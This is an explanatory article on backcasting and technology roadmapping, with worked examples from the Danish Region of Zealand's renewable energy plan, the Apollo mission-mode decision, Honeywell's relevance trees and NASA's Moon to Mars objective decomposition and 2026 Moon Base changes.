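# Backcasting and technology roadmapping for research programmes, from spaceflight and energy to verifiable AI safety

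## What backcasting and technology roadmapping are

Backcasting is a planning method in which people describe a future they want, then work backward to the present to find out what must be true, and what someone must do, before that future can arrive. Technology roadmapping is a method of organising research and development that produces a technology roadmap, a dated chart linking goals to the systems that serve them and to the research those systems need. Energy analysts developed backcasting in the 1970s, while roadmapping developed in aerospace and electronics from the 1960s onward. Governments, companies and whole industries now use both methods, and researchers have more recently begun using them to plan for AI systems whose safety can be verified.

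Both methods differ from forecasting, which uses present conditions and trends to estimate what is likely to happen. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) follows a scheme that Lena Börjeson and colleagues published in 2006. The scheme sorts studies of the future by the question they answer. Predictive studies answer "What will happen?", explorative studies "What can happen?", and normative studies "How can a specific target be reached?" Forecasting is predictive and backcasting is normative. "Normative" here means only that the study starts from a goal, not that the goal is good.

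Roadmapping also usually starts from goals, but it adds a timeline. Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, reduces it to a few questions that an organisation has to answer together: why it needs to act, what it should do, how, and by when.

### One region, three methods

For example, *Back to the Future* (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014) used backcasting to work out how the Danish Region of Zealand, a group of 17 municipalities in the east of the country, could move entirely to renewable energy by 2050. The base year was 2008, when the region's energy demand was 96 petajoules (about 26,700 gigawatt-hours).

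A forecaster would project demand for heating, transport, industry and electricity forward from that year. Damsø and colleagues did this too, and found that demand would almost double if left unchecked, to 187 petajoules in 2050. That number helps a utility decide how much to build, but it does not show whether renewable sources could meet the demand.

To backcast, the planners began instead with an end state, which is the outcome a programme aims for, stated so that one can check whether the programme has reached it. They chose a wholly renewable energy supply in 2050, produced within the region. They put the region's measurable renewable resources at 129 petajoules, assuming that it imports no biomass and continues to produce as much food as before. Unchecked demand would exceed that supply by 58 petajoules, but energy savings and better efficiency could reduce demand to 75 petajoules,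 which is within the supply.

The desired future is therefore achievable on paper, but only with the savings. The margin is smaller than it looks from the totals, because some energy is lost in conversion and wind power is not available on demand. In Damsø and colleagues' system, electricity supplies 75% of the energy for transport, heat pumps warm many rural houses, and plants burning gas made from biomass help to balance the grid. Total electricity consumption rises by 122%.

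An enabling technology is a technical capability needed to reach the end state, or to follow one route to it. In Zealand, one example is a means of balancing a grid that runs largely on wind. A gap is the difference between present and required capability where both are known, such as the difference between the electricity the region could deliver in 2008 and the much larger amount it would need in 2050.

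Damsø and colleagues describe a pathway but do not produce a dated roadmap. A roadmap for the balancing problem would show which storage, transmission and gas technologies the region needs, which of them still need research, and when each has to be ready. It would include milestones, which are dated, checkable results that show whether the plan is on course. An invented example is "A plant fired by biomass gas has balanced the local grid through a whole winter by 2032." The roadmap would also include decision points, which are times set in advance for deciding, based on evidence, whether to continue, switch route or stop.

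The Zealand plan contains something close to decision points, which the planners called turning points. They proposed hybrid cars as an early step, since hybrids start the move to electricity while keeping a fuel-based route open, and gas-fired plants that operators could later convert from natural gas to biomass gas. To make a turning point into a decision point, a planner would have to write down the date and the evidence that would decide the choice.

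### Where backcasting came from

Planning from a goal is much older than the word "backcasting". In 1967 Erich Jantsch, writing for the OECD, distinguished between exploratory forecasting, which works forward from what exists, and normative forecasting, which sets goals for technology to meet. The Apollo programme was an example of normative forecasting.

Backcasting emerged as a distinct method from the energy debates of the 1970s. In *Energy Strategy* (1976), the American physicist Amory Lovins set out two energy choices then facing the United States. He favoured what he called the soft path, built on efficient use and on renewable sources matched in scale and quality to what people need energy for. In *Soft Energy Paths* (1977), he described his reasoning as backward-looking analysis.

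Other groups soon worked the same way. *Decentralized Energy Studies* (Wallace, 1980) compiled twenty of their studies for the Solar Energy Research Institute, a US Department of Energy laboratory, including a set covering the ten Canadian provinces. The researchers started with the services that energy provides, such as warm rooms and lit streets. They looked for ways to provide these with less energy, then for renewable sources to supply the energy still needed. They picked a date far enough off for equipment to wear out and institutions to change, and worked backward to see which technologies had to be in use and when.

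Work of this kind runs backward in a second sense, from use to source. The philosopher Cliff Hooker made this explicit in *Towards a Philosophy and Practice of Energy Policy Making*, which derives the demand for fuels from the services a society wants, and the demand for raw resources from the fuels. If there are not enough resources, the designer goes back and changes the technologies. Hooker also insisted that somebody's values decide which services come first, so a plan built this way should state those values openly.

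The name "backcasting" comes from the Canadian researcher John Robinson. Histories of the method usually date it to his article *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed that analysts set policy goals and then determine how to meet them. But the word appeared in print at least two years earlier, in Wallace's compendium, dated March 1980, which uses it to describe a study that Robinson and seven colleagues completed in August 1977. They assumed several levels of Canadian energy consumption for 2025 and analysed what technical and policy changes each would require. They counted every technically feasible efficiency measure, whatever its cost, so the study tested only whether each level was physically possible.

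Swedish researchers developed a parallel version of backcasting at about the same time, with a somewhat different typology. Kishita and colleagues point to work by Måns Lönnroth and others from 1980, and three of Wallace's twenty entries are Swedish. From the mid-1980s, planners applied the method beyond energy, to water, transport and other questions of sustainable development. In the early 1990s, groups in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada began to involve citizens and other affected parties.

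### Where roadmapping came from

The usual account of technology roadmapping begins at Motorola, the American electronics company, where managers in the mid-1970s wanted to align expensive investments in fast-changing technologies with the products they hoped to sell. Charles Willyard and Cheryl McClees described the resulting process in 1987, in the first journal paper on the subject. Their example, for car radios, put planned products and the technologies behind them on one chart covering the next ten years. Motorola's roadmaps also included a "minority report", so that promising ideas without consensus support would still reach senior management.

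Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, searched archives of technical reports and found that the practice goes back at least to the 1960s. In 1963 NASA engineers working on nuclear rockets drew what they called a "coarse roadmap" of space missions, a grid of nine boxes with columns for Earth orbit, the Moon and the planets, and rows for unmanned flights, early manned flights and regular operations. In 1967 Boeing's space division charted how the scientific instruments on a series of Mars missions might evolve. A 1976 Lockheed report on civilian drones showed users, systems and technology development on one diagram, about twenty years before the European companies that usually get the credit for that layered form. By the late 1970s the US Department of Energy and its laboratories were producing similar charts for solar heating and fusion.

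Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. The NASA chart is called a roadmap but has no dates on it, although the accompanying text discusses timing (a lunar base in the later 1970s, manned flights to Mars or Venus after 1980). The solar heating chart of 1978 has the form of a roadmap, but the report around it never uses the word. How early roadmapping began therefore depends partly on what counts as a roadmap. It seems safe to say that Motorola made the method widely known, and that engineers in aerospace and energy had been using something very like it for a decade or more. Kerr and Phaal do not claim to have found the true beginning, and they allow that earlier examples may turn up. The older account also persists in Phaal's own overview of January 2020, which credits Motorola with developing the method.

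### When backcasting suits a problem better than forecasting

The Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg gave the standard answer in his article "Essence of Backcasting" (1996). Sustainable Brands' *Backcasting* gives a list of conditions that follows his closely:

- The problem is complex and affects many sectors and levels of society.
- Incremental change is not enough.
- Externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, play a large part, and the market does not deal with them satisfactorily.
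- Dominant trends, on which forecasts often rest, are themselves part of the problem.

The last condition distinguishes the two methods most clearly. A forecast extends trends, so it also extends the problem. In Zealand the trend was a near doubling of demand. A planner who took the 187 petajoules as given would have looked for more supply and might never have asked how much of the demand was necessary. The other conditions hold there as well. The change affects heating, transport, industry and electricity at the same time, and the climate damage from burning fossil fuels is a textbook externality.

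A long horizon also matters because it leaves room for deliberate choice. Process Arts quotes a definition by the political scientist Robert Paehlke that puts the usual end point 25 to 50 years away. Damsø and colleagues note that energy plants commonly last 20 to 50 years. Over such a period, most of today's equipment will therefore come up for replacement, but much of what people build in the next few years will still be running at the end.

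A planner can also use these conditions to decide when not to use backcasting. A grid operator preparing for next winter, for example, needs a forecast. One of the procedures that Kishita and colleagues compare includes an early check on whether the goal seems reachable without structural change. If it does, ordinary planning is enough. Kishita and colleagues would reserve the word "backcasting" for goals that present structures cannot deliver. Many people use it for any plan that fixes the desired future first and works backward. This looser sense is more useful for research programmes, where it is often unclear at the start how much will have to change.

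### How the methods differ and how they combine

A backcast tests whether a wanted future is reachable. Under Paehlke's definition, it determines whether that future is physically feasible and which policies would be needed to get there, but not how probable it is. A favourable result means that the planners found at least one route that nothing they know of rules out, though that route may still be unlikely. An unfavourable result can be just as useful, because it shows that they need to change the goal or the assumptions before anyone spends money on the route.

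Roadmapping addresses the different problem of getting research to serve a need and arrive in time. Phaal describes a global packaging company whose central laboratory had a history of developing interesting technologies that the business units never used. Managers feared deep cuts to the research budget, or even the laboratory's closure. In a series of workshops, staff from the laboratory and each business unit agreed which opportunities to pursue, which technologies these would need, and when. They did not have to ask whether the future they wanted was possible. They then compared their list with current projects, strengthened those that matched, and moved money to needs that no project covered.

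Such a document must show timing to count as a roadmap. In 1997, a working group of the European Industrial Research Management Association, drawing on the experience of some 27 companies, called time the "prime parameter". Two diagrams that the oil company BP published in 1995 show no timing, so Kerr and Phaal classify them as strategy maps rather than roadmaps. A backcast does not need a full schedule, and the Zealand study did not have one.

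The methods overlap, however. The same working group described "backwards" roadmapping, in which a company first sets a target and then works out how to reach it, and "forwards" roadmapping, in which it starts from a technology and looks for needs the technology might meet. Backwards roadmapping is close to backcasting with dates attached, though it usually covers a shorter period. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, planned five to seven years ahead.

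The methods can do different jobs in a single plan. Forecasts supply the baseline and show what would happen if nobody acts. The backcast fixes the end state, tests it and yields a list of requirements, and the roadmap turns these into research tasks with dates, milestones and decision points. Later results and new forecasts can also lead planners to revise the end state. Suppose that by 2030 energy savings in Zealand were far below the estimate, and a new forecast put demand in 2050 above the 129 petajoules the region can supply. The planners would have to reconsider the end state and decide, for instance, whether to allow imports of renewable energy after all, because rescheduling milestones would not fix the shortfall.

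## How to state the end state

John Robinson, who named backcasting, also gave it a six-step procedure that many later planners have adapted. He intended it for studies that look 20 to 100 years ahead (Robinson, 1990, *Futures under glass*).

| Step | What it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Determine objectives | The purpose of the study, the period and area it covers, and the number of futures it will describe |
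| 2. Specify goals, constraints and targets | The end state, with the conditions that any acceptable future has to meet |
| 3. Describe the present system | A baseline of what people now produce and consume, in physical quantities |
| 4. Specify exogenous variables | Assumptions about things the plan cannot change, such as population growth |
| 5. Undertake scenario analysis | One or more worked-out futures whose quantities add up |
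| 6. Undertake impact analysis | Estimates of social, economic and environmental effects, to compare with the goals from step 2 |

After the comparison in step 6, the planner may have to return to an earlier step. For example, if a scenario meets its energy target but uses more land than the constraints allow, the planner has to change the scenario, the assumptions or the goal.

Damsø and colleagues compared these steps with four later procedures and found that most also begin with the goal, before the present system. For Zealand they drew mainly on a variant from British decarbonisation studies. There, planners set the overall objective first but work out the details of future demand and supply only after describing the current system, because it is hard to put numbers on a future energy system without knowing today's. This order seems sensible for research programmes too.

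### The participatory version

Robinson's procedure does not specify who should set the goals. Quist and Vergragt (2006), in *Past and future backcasting*, proposed a five-stage framework that brings in companies, researchers, government and the public. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) list what each stage yields:

1. Strategic problem orientation yields an analysis of the problem, including the assumptions and values that participants agree to start from.
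2. The normative future image is the vision, a description of the future they want.
3. Backcasting yields a list of what is necessary to get there.
4. Elaboration and analysis turn that list into an action agenda.
5. Embedding yields follow-up, meaning that organisations take on the agenda and begin work.

The slides' example is Novel Protein Foods, a Dutch study of meat substitutes. Its backcasting stage identified a need for new knowledge about foods and how to produce them, a smaller livestock sector, a new industry alongside it, and consumers who would accept a different place for meat in their diet. A list of enabling technologies would have left out most of these requirements.

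Robinson's procedure ends by testing the future on paper, while the Dutch version ends by trying to get somebody to act on it. Getting somebody to act is difficult, and Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, observe that researchers have written a great deal about making visions but much less about getting from a vision to present policy.

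### A full picture or a few principles

A planner can describe the end state in detail or list only the conditions it has to satisfy. The Natural Step, an organisation that promotes sustainability planning, compares the detailed description to a jigsaw puzzle with the finished image on the box. Planning from conditions is more like chess, where a player knows what checkmate is without knowing which of the many possible final positions will occur.

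Holmberg and Robèrt (2000), in *Backcasting - a framework for strategic planning*, developed the chess approach with The Natural Step. Their framework rests on four principles for a sustainable society. In such a society, substances taken from the Earth's crust do not keep building up in nature, and neither do substances that society makes. People do not keep degrading nature physically, for example by clearing forests faster than they regrow, and people everywhere can meet their needs.

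Alliance-SSD's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development* explains where the principles came from. Their designers asked how a society could destroy the system it depends on, traced many harms back to a few basic errors, and negated each error to form a principle. They wanted the principles to be necessary, sufficient, general, concrete and distinct. "Sufficient" is the most demanding criterion, because it means that a society that satisfies all the principles has succeeded. "Distinct" means that the principles do not overlap, so planners can monitor each one separately and see which of them a trade-off affects.

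The Natural Step argues for stating the end state as principles because large groups can seldom agree on one detailed future, and because too much detail rules out solutions nobody has thought of yet. Principles also let an organisation start before it knows the final design. Holmberg and Robèrt advise organisations to look for investments that pay back fairly quickly and can serve as platforms for later ones.

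But principles do not show whether there are enough resources. Zealand's planners could compare demand with supply only because they had put numbers on both. Sustainability Methods' *Visioning & Backcasting* points out, however, that every added target gives the backcast more to account for. People may also agree on principles so readily because the principles postpone the arguments. Two companies may both accept that "people can meet their needs" but disagree about who should pay for it.

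The approaches can work together. *Backcasting - What is a sustainable future and how do we reach it?* (2014), a book chapter that starts from the same principles, suggests combining them with scenarios. A research programme might fix a few principles as its end state, then describe one or two futures in detail that satisfy them, to find out what technology each would need.

### One end state or several, with or without a date

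A single end state makes it easier to direct money and to judge whether the programme has succeeded, while several make it easier to see what each would cost and to notice assumptions that a single one would hide. Robinson wanted backcasts to compare the implications of different futures. Carlsson-Kanyama, Dreborg and colleagues gave local participants in five European cities several images of sustainable household consumption to discuss (*Participative backcasting*, 2008).

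Planners can also keep one target and describe different futures in which it is met. Wilson and colleagues describe COOL, a Dutch project that aimed to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050. Its participants worked with two images of the future, one built around market dynamics and the other around social adaptability. A measure required in both futures is a safer early investment than one required in only one of them. This is probably the best way for a research programme to use rival images, because the programme keeps a single test of success.

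New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises planners to explore a range of possible futures in a separate exercise before describing the one they want. Otherwise, the future they describe may be little more than a projection of the present.

Whether to give the end state a date is a separate choice. With a date, planners can work out how fast capability has to grow and when to order equipment with a long lead time. They can also rule out routes that would take too long, but a date set too early can eliminate the best route in favour of the quickest. The Natural Step's principles have no date, which suits conditions that a society has to keep meeting indefinitely. If nobody knows whether a result is possible, a fixed date for the end state may be a guess, and it is more honest to set dates for the next experiment and the decision that depends on it.

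### Who writes it

Experts can produce a consistent end state relatively quickly, but the people who will live with the result know things the experts do not and have a better claim to decide which harms are acceptable. They may also be more willing to carry out a plan they helped to write, though how far participation has had lasting effects is a historical question.

Broad participation takes time. The Dutch Sustainable Technology Development programme, which included the protein study, involved government, business, research bodies and public interest groups and ran for eight years. A project on the region around Vancouver, with only government participants, took six months, according to Wilson and colleagues. The projects also differed in scope, so participation does not explain the whole difference in duration.

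The Vancouver project also shows a way to divide the labour. Policy-makers chose what they valued, and a computer model calculated the consequences and kept the future consistent. The policy-makers could then change their choices when they saw the trade-offs. Experts who write an end state alone have to supply both the values and the consistency, so Hooker's advice to state values openly applies to them as well.

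### Three tests

A usable end state lets someone check whether the programme has reached it, leaves open how to get there, and states its limits on cost and harm.

Checking whether an end state has been reached usually requires a number, though a number is not always enough. Sustainability Methods gives the 1.5°C goal, which governments adopted in Paris in 2015, as an example of a good vision. But the Paris Agreement does not say over how many years to average the temperature, so one very hot year does not settle whether the world has missed the goal. Along with the target, a planner should write down how it will be measured and by whom.

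The Sustainable Technology Development programme turned "sustainable" into a checkable target with the formula I = P × A × T, in which I is total environmental impact, P is population, A is wealth per person and T is the impact of producing one unit of wealth. The planners assumed that population would double and wealth per person would grow fivefold, and they wanted to halve the total impact. T would then have to fall to 0.5 ÷ (2 × 5), or one twentieth of its starting value. They called this target "factor 20".

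Planners can use a distinction from decision analysis to test whether a goal leaves the means open. Wilson and colleagues separate ends objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which only represent progress towards those ends. Planners can tell them apart by repeatedly asking why an objective matters. If it matters because it serves a further purpose, it is a means objective, and there may be other ways to serve that purpose.

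The end state should include limits because almost any goal is easier to reach if cost and harm are ignored. Zealand's planners ruled out biomass imports because growing the biomass could change land use elsewhere. Without that limit, the region could have met its target while causing damage abroad.

### Apollo

On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to "landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to the Earth" before the end of the decade. He specified an outcome, a deadline and a safety requirement, but not a method, which NASA took more than a year to choose.

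NASA compared three main routes:

- In direct ascent, a huge rocket called Nova would send one spacecraft straight to the Moon. The whole craft would land, take off again and fly home.
- In Earth orbit rendezvous, smaller Saturn rockets would launch the parts or the fuel separately. Crews would join them near Earth, and the assembled craft would then land on the Moon and return as in direct ascent.
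- In lunar orbit rendezvous, a single Saturn V would send two craft together. One would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down and brought them back up to it.

Many engineers at first favoured direct ascent because it needed no rendezvous, which nobody had yet carried out in space. But the Nova rocket it required would have taken long enough to build to threaten the deadline. Earth orbit rendezvous avoided Nova but needed several launches in close succession, and engineers would still have had to land a large, heavy craft on the Moon.

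Lunar orbit rendezvous saved weight. A craft that lands on the Moon needs fuel to slow down and more fuel to take off, and every extra tonne it carries increases both. The fuel for the journey home and the heat shield for re-entry are useless on the lunar surface, so it makes sense to leave them in orbit. On Apollo 11 the lander weighed about 15 tonnes, while the craft that stayed in orbit weighed about 29. The mission therefore fitted on one Saturn V, and engineers could design the lander purely for landing.

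Critics objected that lunar orbit rendezvous was unsafe, because two astronauts would die if it failed, whereas a crew could come home after a failed rendezvous near Earth. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, argued that crews could master the manoeuvre, and in November 1961 he bypassed his superiors to press the case. Wernher von Braun, whose centre built the Saturn rockets, had preferred Earth orbit rendezvous. He came to support the lunar method in June 1962, mainly because he thought it offered the best chance of success within the decade. NASA announced the choice on 11 July 1962, although Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, kept contesting it into the autumn. NASA then used the Gemini flights to practise rendezvous in Earth orbit.

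The wording of the goal affected the decision. The deadline counted against Nova, and because Kennedy had promised a safe return, the advocates of lunar rendezvous had to answer the strongest objection to their plan. If he had committed the country to Nova, which many engineers then expected to build, NASA would have found it much harder to change its mind.

The goal was weaker on cost. Kennedy's speech estimated that the enlarged space effort would cost seven to nine billion dollars over five years, but it set no ceiling. Apollo is therefore a poor guide for programmes that cannot count on funding on that scale.

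### Three ways to get it wrong

A goal is too vague if nobody can describe a result that would count as failure. Wilson and colleagues list a European project that aimed at "sustainable households by 2050". Almost any household could qualify without further targets, though the project did adopt a factor 20 target. "Safe AI" is also too vague until someone specifies which systems, which harms and what evidence. Quick, unanimous agreement is another warning sign, since people may be agreeing to different things.

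Other goals presuppose a solution, as "Build Nova" would have done. Zealand's end state, which requires the region to produce its renewable energy itself, is more arguable. If the purpose is only to cut emissions, wind power from a neighbouring region would do as well. If people in Zealand value self-sufficiency for its own sake, the requirement belongs in the end state, and the planners should give that as the reason. A goal deserves the same questioning if it names a technology or a supplier, or if the people who wrote it already sell or study the solution.

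The hardest failure to see from inside a programme is a proxy replacing the goal. Factor 20, a twentyfold cut in environmental impact per unit of wealth, was meant to halve total impact if population doubled and wealth per person grew fivefold. If wealth per person grew tenfold instead, engineers could achieve the full twentyfold cut and total impact would still be unchanged, because 2 × 10 × 1/20 = 1.

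Zealand's target has a similar weakness, because it covers only part of the climate problem that motivated it. Energy caused roughly 80% of the region's greenhouse gas emissions in 2008, and farming, solvents and changes in land use caused most of the rest. The target is still useful, but a wholly renewable energy supply would leave the remaining fifth largely untouched.

A planner can look for this failure in advance by trying to describe a future in which the programme meets its measure but misses its purpose. If that is easy, the end state should include the purpose alongside the measure, and the plan should set dates for checking that progress on the measure still serves the purpose. Whether a programme succeeds also depends on whose purpose is being considered. In April 1961 Kennedy asked his vice-president which space projects offered a chance of beating the Soviet Union, and a Moon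 landing was one of several candidates. Apollo achieved that purpose. People who had hoped it would lead to a lasting human presence on the Moon had mistaken the programme's goal for their own, and the last crew left in December 1972.

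## Breaking the end state into required technologies

Once planners have chosen an end state, they decompose it into smaller requirements that together suffice for it, then split those in turn until each piece is small enough for someone to build, buy or study. The result is a tree with the end state at the top and individual technologies at the bottom.

Branches can join at an AND node, where the planners need every branch, or at an OR node, where one is enough. In Apollo, NASA's three possible ways of getting to the Moon formed an OR node, because only one had to work. One of them, lunar orbit rendezvous, was itself an AND node, because it needed a Saturn V, a lander and crews who could dock in lunar orbit.

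A technology may therefore be essential on one route and unnecessary on another. *Moon to Mars Architecture Definition Document* (Merancy, Grantier and colleagues, 2025) describes how NASA chose a power source for the first crews on Mars. The main alternatives were nuclear fission and solar panels with energy storage. Storage is essential on the solar route because crews need electricity at night, but a reactor runs day and night and needs much less. NASA chose fission in 2024. Spending heavily on storage for Mars before that decision would have risked developing a technology needed mainly for the other branch of the OR node.

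### Relevance trees

Planners were already scoring trees like this in the 1960s. The best-known example is Project PATTERN (Planning Assistance Through Technical Evaluation of Relevance Numbers) at Honeywell, an American maker of control systems. Sigford and Parvin (1965), who worked there, describe how experts from several divisions wrote a two-volume scenario as a basis for their judgements. The experts then recorded their collective judgements on thousands of decisions in a "relevance tree", with national objectives at the top and deficiencies in existing technology at the bottom.

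The experts scored the tree one node at a time. They chose criteria and gave them weights that added up to 1. Under each criterion they divided another total of 1 among the branches. A branch's relevance number is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of the criterion. Here is an invented example for a lunar programme with two criteria:

| Branch | Crew safety (weight 0.6) | Scientific return (weight 0.4) | Relevance number |
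|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| Mobility | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Habitation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

Planners score an item lower in the tree by multiplying the numbers along the path from the top. If power has a relevance of 0.42 within the whole programme and energy storage has 0.25 within power, energy storage has 0.42 × 0.25, or about 0.11, within the programme. The University of Udine's *Revelance Tree*, a short guide to the method, suggests three or four levels and warns against overlapping criteria, which would count the same merit twice.

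Relevance numbers divide a fixed total, which is reasonable for sharing a budget among projects that are all worthwhile but not all necessary. They can mislead at an AND node, where every branch is necessary. Habitation scores lowest in the table, but crews cannot stay on the Moon without it. The ranking also depends on how the planners divide the branches. If they split power into two equal branches, each scores 0.21 and falls to the bottom of the list, although the mission has not changed. Relevance numbers also measure how much a branch matters, not how likely it is to succeed.

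### Following one objective to the hardware

NASA now uses decomposition to plan human exploration of the Moon and Mars. It adopted the approach after two earlier plans, announced in 1989 and 2004, failed. After the second failure, NASA kept developing the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion spacecraft without an overall plan. Kurt Vogel, a leader of the new work, told a 2023 meeting that people at NASA had each presented their own project as the most important, SpaceNews reported.

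NASA calls its method "architecting from the right" because it starts with the goals farthest to the right on a timeline and works back. Building then proceeds from left to right. NASA published 63 objectives in 2022 and has updated their decomposition roughly once a year since. Revision C of the decomposition, which Merancy and colleagues published in December 2025, has five levels. The table uses LI-1, the objective for power on the Moon, as an example.

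| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A desired outcome | LI-1, lunar power |
| Characteristics and needs | What the whole system has to provide, with no solution chosen | Electricity for equipment near the south pole when the Sun is out of sight |
| Use case | An operation that would meet the need | UC-P-101 L: power generation and energy storage in the south pole region |
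| Function | An action that some system has to perform | FN-P-101 L: generate power there; FN-P-202 L: store energy there |
| Element | The hardware that performs it | Lunar nuclear fission system |

NASA publishes its exact wording for characteristics and needs in separate spreadsheets, so the entry at that level is only an illustration. The need arises because the Sun stays low at the lunar south pole, so hills cast long shadows. NASA planned for the equipment on the first landings to supply its own electricity, but longer stays in more places will need an outside supply that works in the dark.

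The use case covers both generating and storing power, so it looks like an AND node with a function for each. NASA's *Moon to Mars Architecture Update* (2025) maps the fission system to three functions: generating power, distributing it, and supplying equipment that crews set up on the surface. Storage is not among them, so another element has to provide it. How much storage the base needs depends on how continuously the reactor can run, and this dependence is hard to see from a list of functions.

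Objectives usually branch much more widely than this. According to SpaceNews, NASA split one objective from the first edition, in 2023, on systems that routinely carry crews between lunar orbit and the surface, into five characteristics and needs, six use cases and 17 functions. The functions ranged from assembling the rocket on Earth to recovering the crew after splashdown.

In that edition, all but three of the functions for the first landings matched a programme that NASA was already running, and those three all concerned crew training. The programmes may have been well chosen, or the planners may have had them in mind when they wrote the functions. The objectives were never the tree's only source. Revision C lists seven "legacy decisions" that NASA took before it published the first edition, including one to put a space station called Gateway in orbit around the Moon.

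### Unallocated functions and technology gaps

NASA calls a function unallocated if no element performs it. Identifying these functions is useful because they show where the plan depends on something that nobody has agreed to provide. In Revision C, the unallocated functions take up about one page for the first return to the Moon and about eighteen for the next stage, Foundational Exploration. The difference is unsurprising because NASA has defined the later missions less fully.

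If existing technology can perform an unallocated function, NASA needs a project and a budget but no research. Merancy and colleagues reserve the term "technology gap" for functions that require new technology or a large improvement in performance. For each gap, they record the state of the art and NASA's target performance. Since 2025, NASA has also listed "data gaps", where it lacks information such as accurate elevation maps of landing sites.

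As NASA's *Architecting from the Right* explains, the agency tries to define each technology gap by the capability needed, without specifying which technology should supply it. This keeps the OR nodes open, so a company with an unexpected idea can still compete. In practice the wording is sometimes less neutral. One gap added in 2025 concerns "additive/subtractive construction", which means building up or cutting away material to make structures such as walls and paths from local resources. That wording rules out walls made on Earth. There may be good reasons to exclude them, since sending cargo to the Moon is expensive, but the gap specifies a method as well as a capability.

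Four measures determine a gap's priority, listed here from the heaviest weight to the lightest:

- Criticality is how far closing the gap would enable or improve the planned missions.
- Urgency is how soon investment has to begin, given when NASA needs the capability and how long development is likely to take.
- Breadth is how many parts of the architecture would use the result, such as power, mobility and habitation.
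- Depth is how far the need for the technology depends on decisions that NASA has yet to make.

NASA leaves cost out, reasoning that it depends on the particular solution and doesn't measure how much the missions need the capability. That is consistent with solution-neutral gaps, but it means the list cannot serve as a budget, since two gaps may have the same priority even if one would cost a hundred times as much to close. None of the four measures is a probability of success either, although urgency partly reflects difficulty because it depends on development time.

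The list also leaves out the first return to the Moon, because existing programmes manage their own development for those missions. It therefore doesn't cover the technical risks of the next landing.

### What the 2026 changes did to the plan

NASA changed course just over three months after Revision C was published. On 24 March 2026 its administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that the United States would build a Moon Base near the lunar south pole. NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026) sets out three phases, which would deliver about 4,000, 60,000 and 150,000 kilograms of payload to the surface and lead to a continuous human presence.

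The hardware plan changed most. NASA reassigned Gateway's Power and Propulsion Element, the module that was to power and move the station, to a mission called Space Reactor 1 Freedom. That mission will test nuclear electric propulsion, in which a reactor generates the electricity for a spacecraft's engines. The crew schedule also changed, from the one crewed mission a year that Revision C assumed to two a year in the Moon Base plan, on the way to continuous occupation.

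The objectives and functions held up better. The goal for lunar infrastructure in Revision C already included a continuous human presence, and NASA reused the functions, technology gaps and data gaps to guide investment in the base. A function such as "generate power in the south pole region" is as relevant to a Moon Base as it was to the earlier plan. This is good evidence for keeping specific hardware out of the upper levels of a tree, though it comes from NASA's own account and doesn't show that the list is complete.

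A stable list of functions does not protect the organisations that build the elements. The European, Japanese and Canadian space agencies and a space centre in the United Arab Emirates had agreed to provide parts of Gateway. A planner who expects partners to invest in hardware should state which function each element serves and how firm the commitment to it is.

For the first phase of the base, NASA lists "functional gaps", which include both functions not assigned to any element and functions that need better performance. Power generation is on the list although Revision C had already assigned it to the fission system, so a function can evidently be assigned before the capability exists. NASA's early targets are modest. It wants to demonstrate 5 kilowatts of generation and storage, and equipment that can survive more than 120 hours of darkness.

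The guide also mislabels energy storage at the south pole as FN-P-102 L, which in Revision C is the code for generating power elsewhere on the Moon. A company that looked up the code would find the wrong requirement. Anyone who maintains a large tree needs to check for such errors whenever they reuse part of it.

### Shortfalls and the 2026 ranking

NASA's technology directorate keeps a separate, broader list of "shortfalls", which *Civil Space Shortfalls* defines as technology areas that need further development for future missions. Unlike a gap, a shortfall may have no known target, only a known current state of the art.

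A planner can measure progress toward a requirement only once the requirement is known. If a hypothetical battery works down to −40°C and the mission needs −100°C, the planner can track how much of the 60-degree gap has been closed. If nobody yet knows how cold the battery will get, the planner has to find out first, because until then nobody can tell whether the work is halfway done.

In 2024 NASA asked people to score 187 shortfalls as 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9. NASA's *Civil Space Shortfall Ranking* (2024) counts 1,231 responses, 769 from inside the agency and 462 from outside. For 2026 NASA merged the 187 shortfalls into 32 broader categories and received 454 responses from outside the agency (NASA, 2026). The two outside counts are similar but not strictly comparable, because some organisations sent one response on behalf of many people in 2024, whereas NASA treated every response in 2026 as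 one person's view.

The top-ranked shortfall was the infrastructure and capabilities equipment needs to operate on the Moon for long periods. ASME's *NASA Identifies Critical Technology Shortfalls for Future Space Missions*, a summary by an American engineering society, lists advanced computing on board spacecraft third.

Merging the 187 technologies into 32 categories makes the exercise much easier to complete, so more respondents can consider the whole list. Few people can judge 187 technologies, and someone who tries may leave many blank or score them carelessly. Broad categories also reduce the temptation to divide a favourite subject into many entries.

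The drawback is that one score has to cover several different needs. NASA's 2024 list had eight shortfalls for power alone, including one for high-power generation on the Moon and Mars and another for powering small systems that get no sunlight. If a respondent considers one of these urgent and the other nearly solved, a single score for both will hide that opinion. NASA did keep the specific needs as descriptions under each category, but they are not ranked separately.

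This matters because each category is an AND node. The Office of Space Commerce's *NASA Seeks Feedback on Civil Space Technology Shortfalls* specifies that overcoming a shortfall requires achieving all the functions under it. One unsolved function can therefore keep the shortfall open, and the category's rank does not show which function that is.

When deciding what to fund, NASA returned to a much finer level of detail than the 32 categories. It chose 40 focus areas for its 2026 investments, using the ranking together with its Moon Base plans, scientific priorities and opportunities to work with other agencies. The list, which SpaceQ reproduces in full, has separate entries, for example, for transferring very cold fluids between spacecraft in weightlessness and in partial gravity.

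The ranking also reflects only the views of those who chose to reply. NASA describes the top results as what "industry is most eager to solve". Companies may be eager to solve a problem because it blocks a mission or because they already sell part of the solution. The technology gaps in Revision C have a firmer basis in this respect because NASA derives them from its objectives, but they depend on a correct decomposition.

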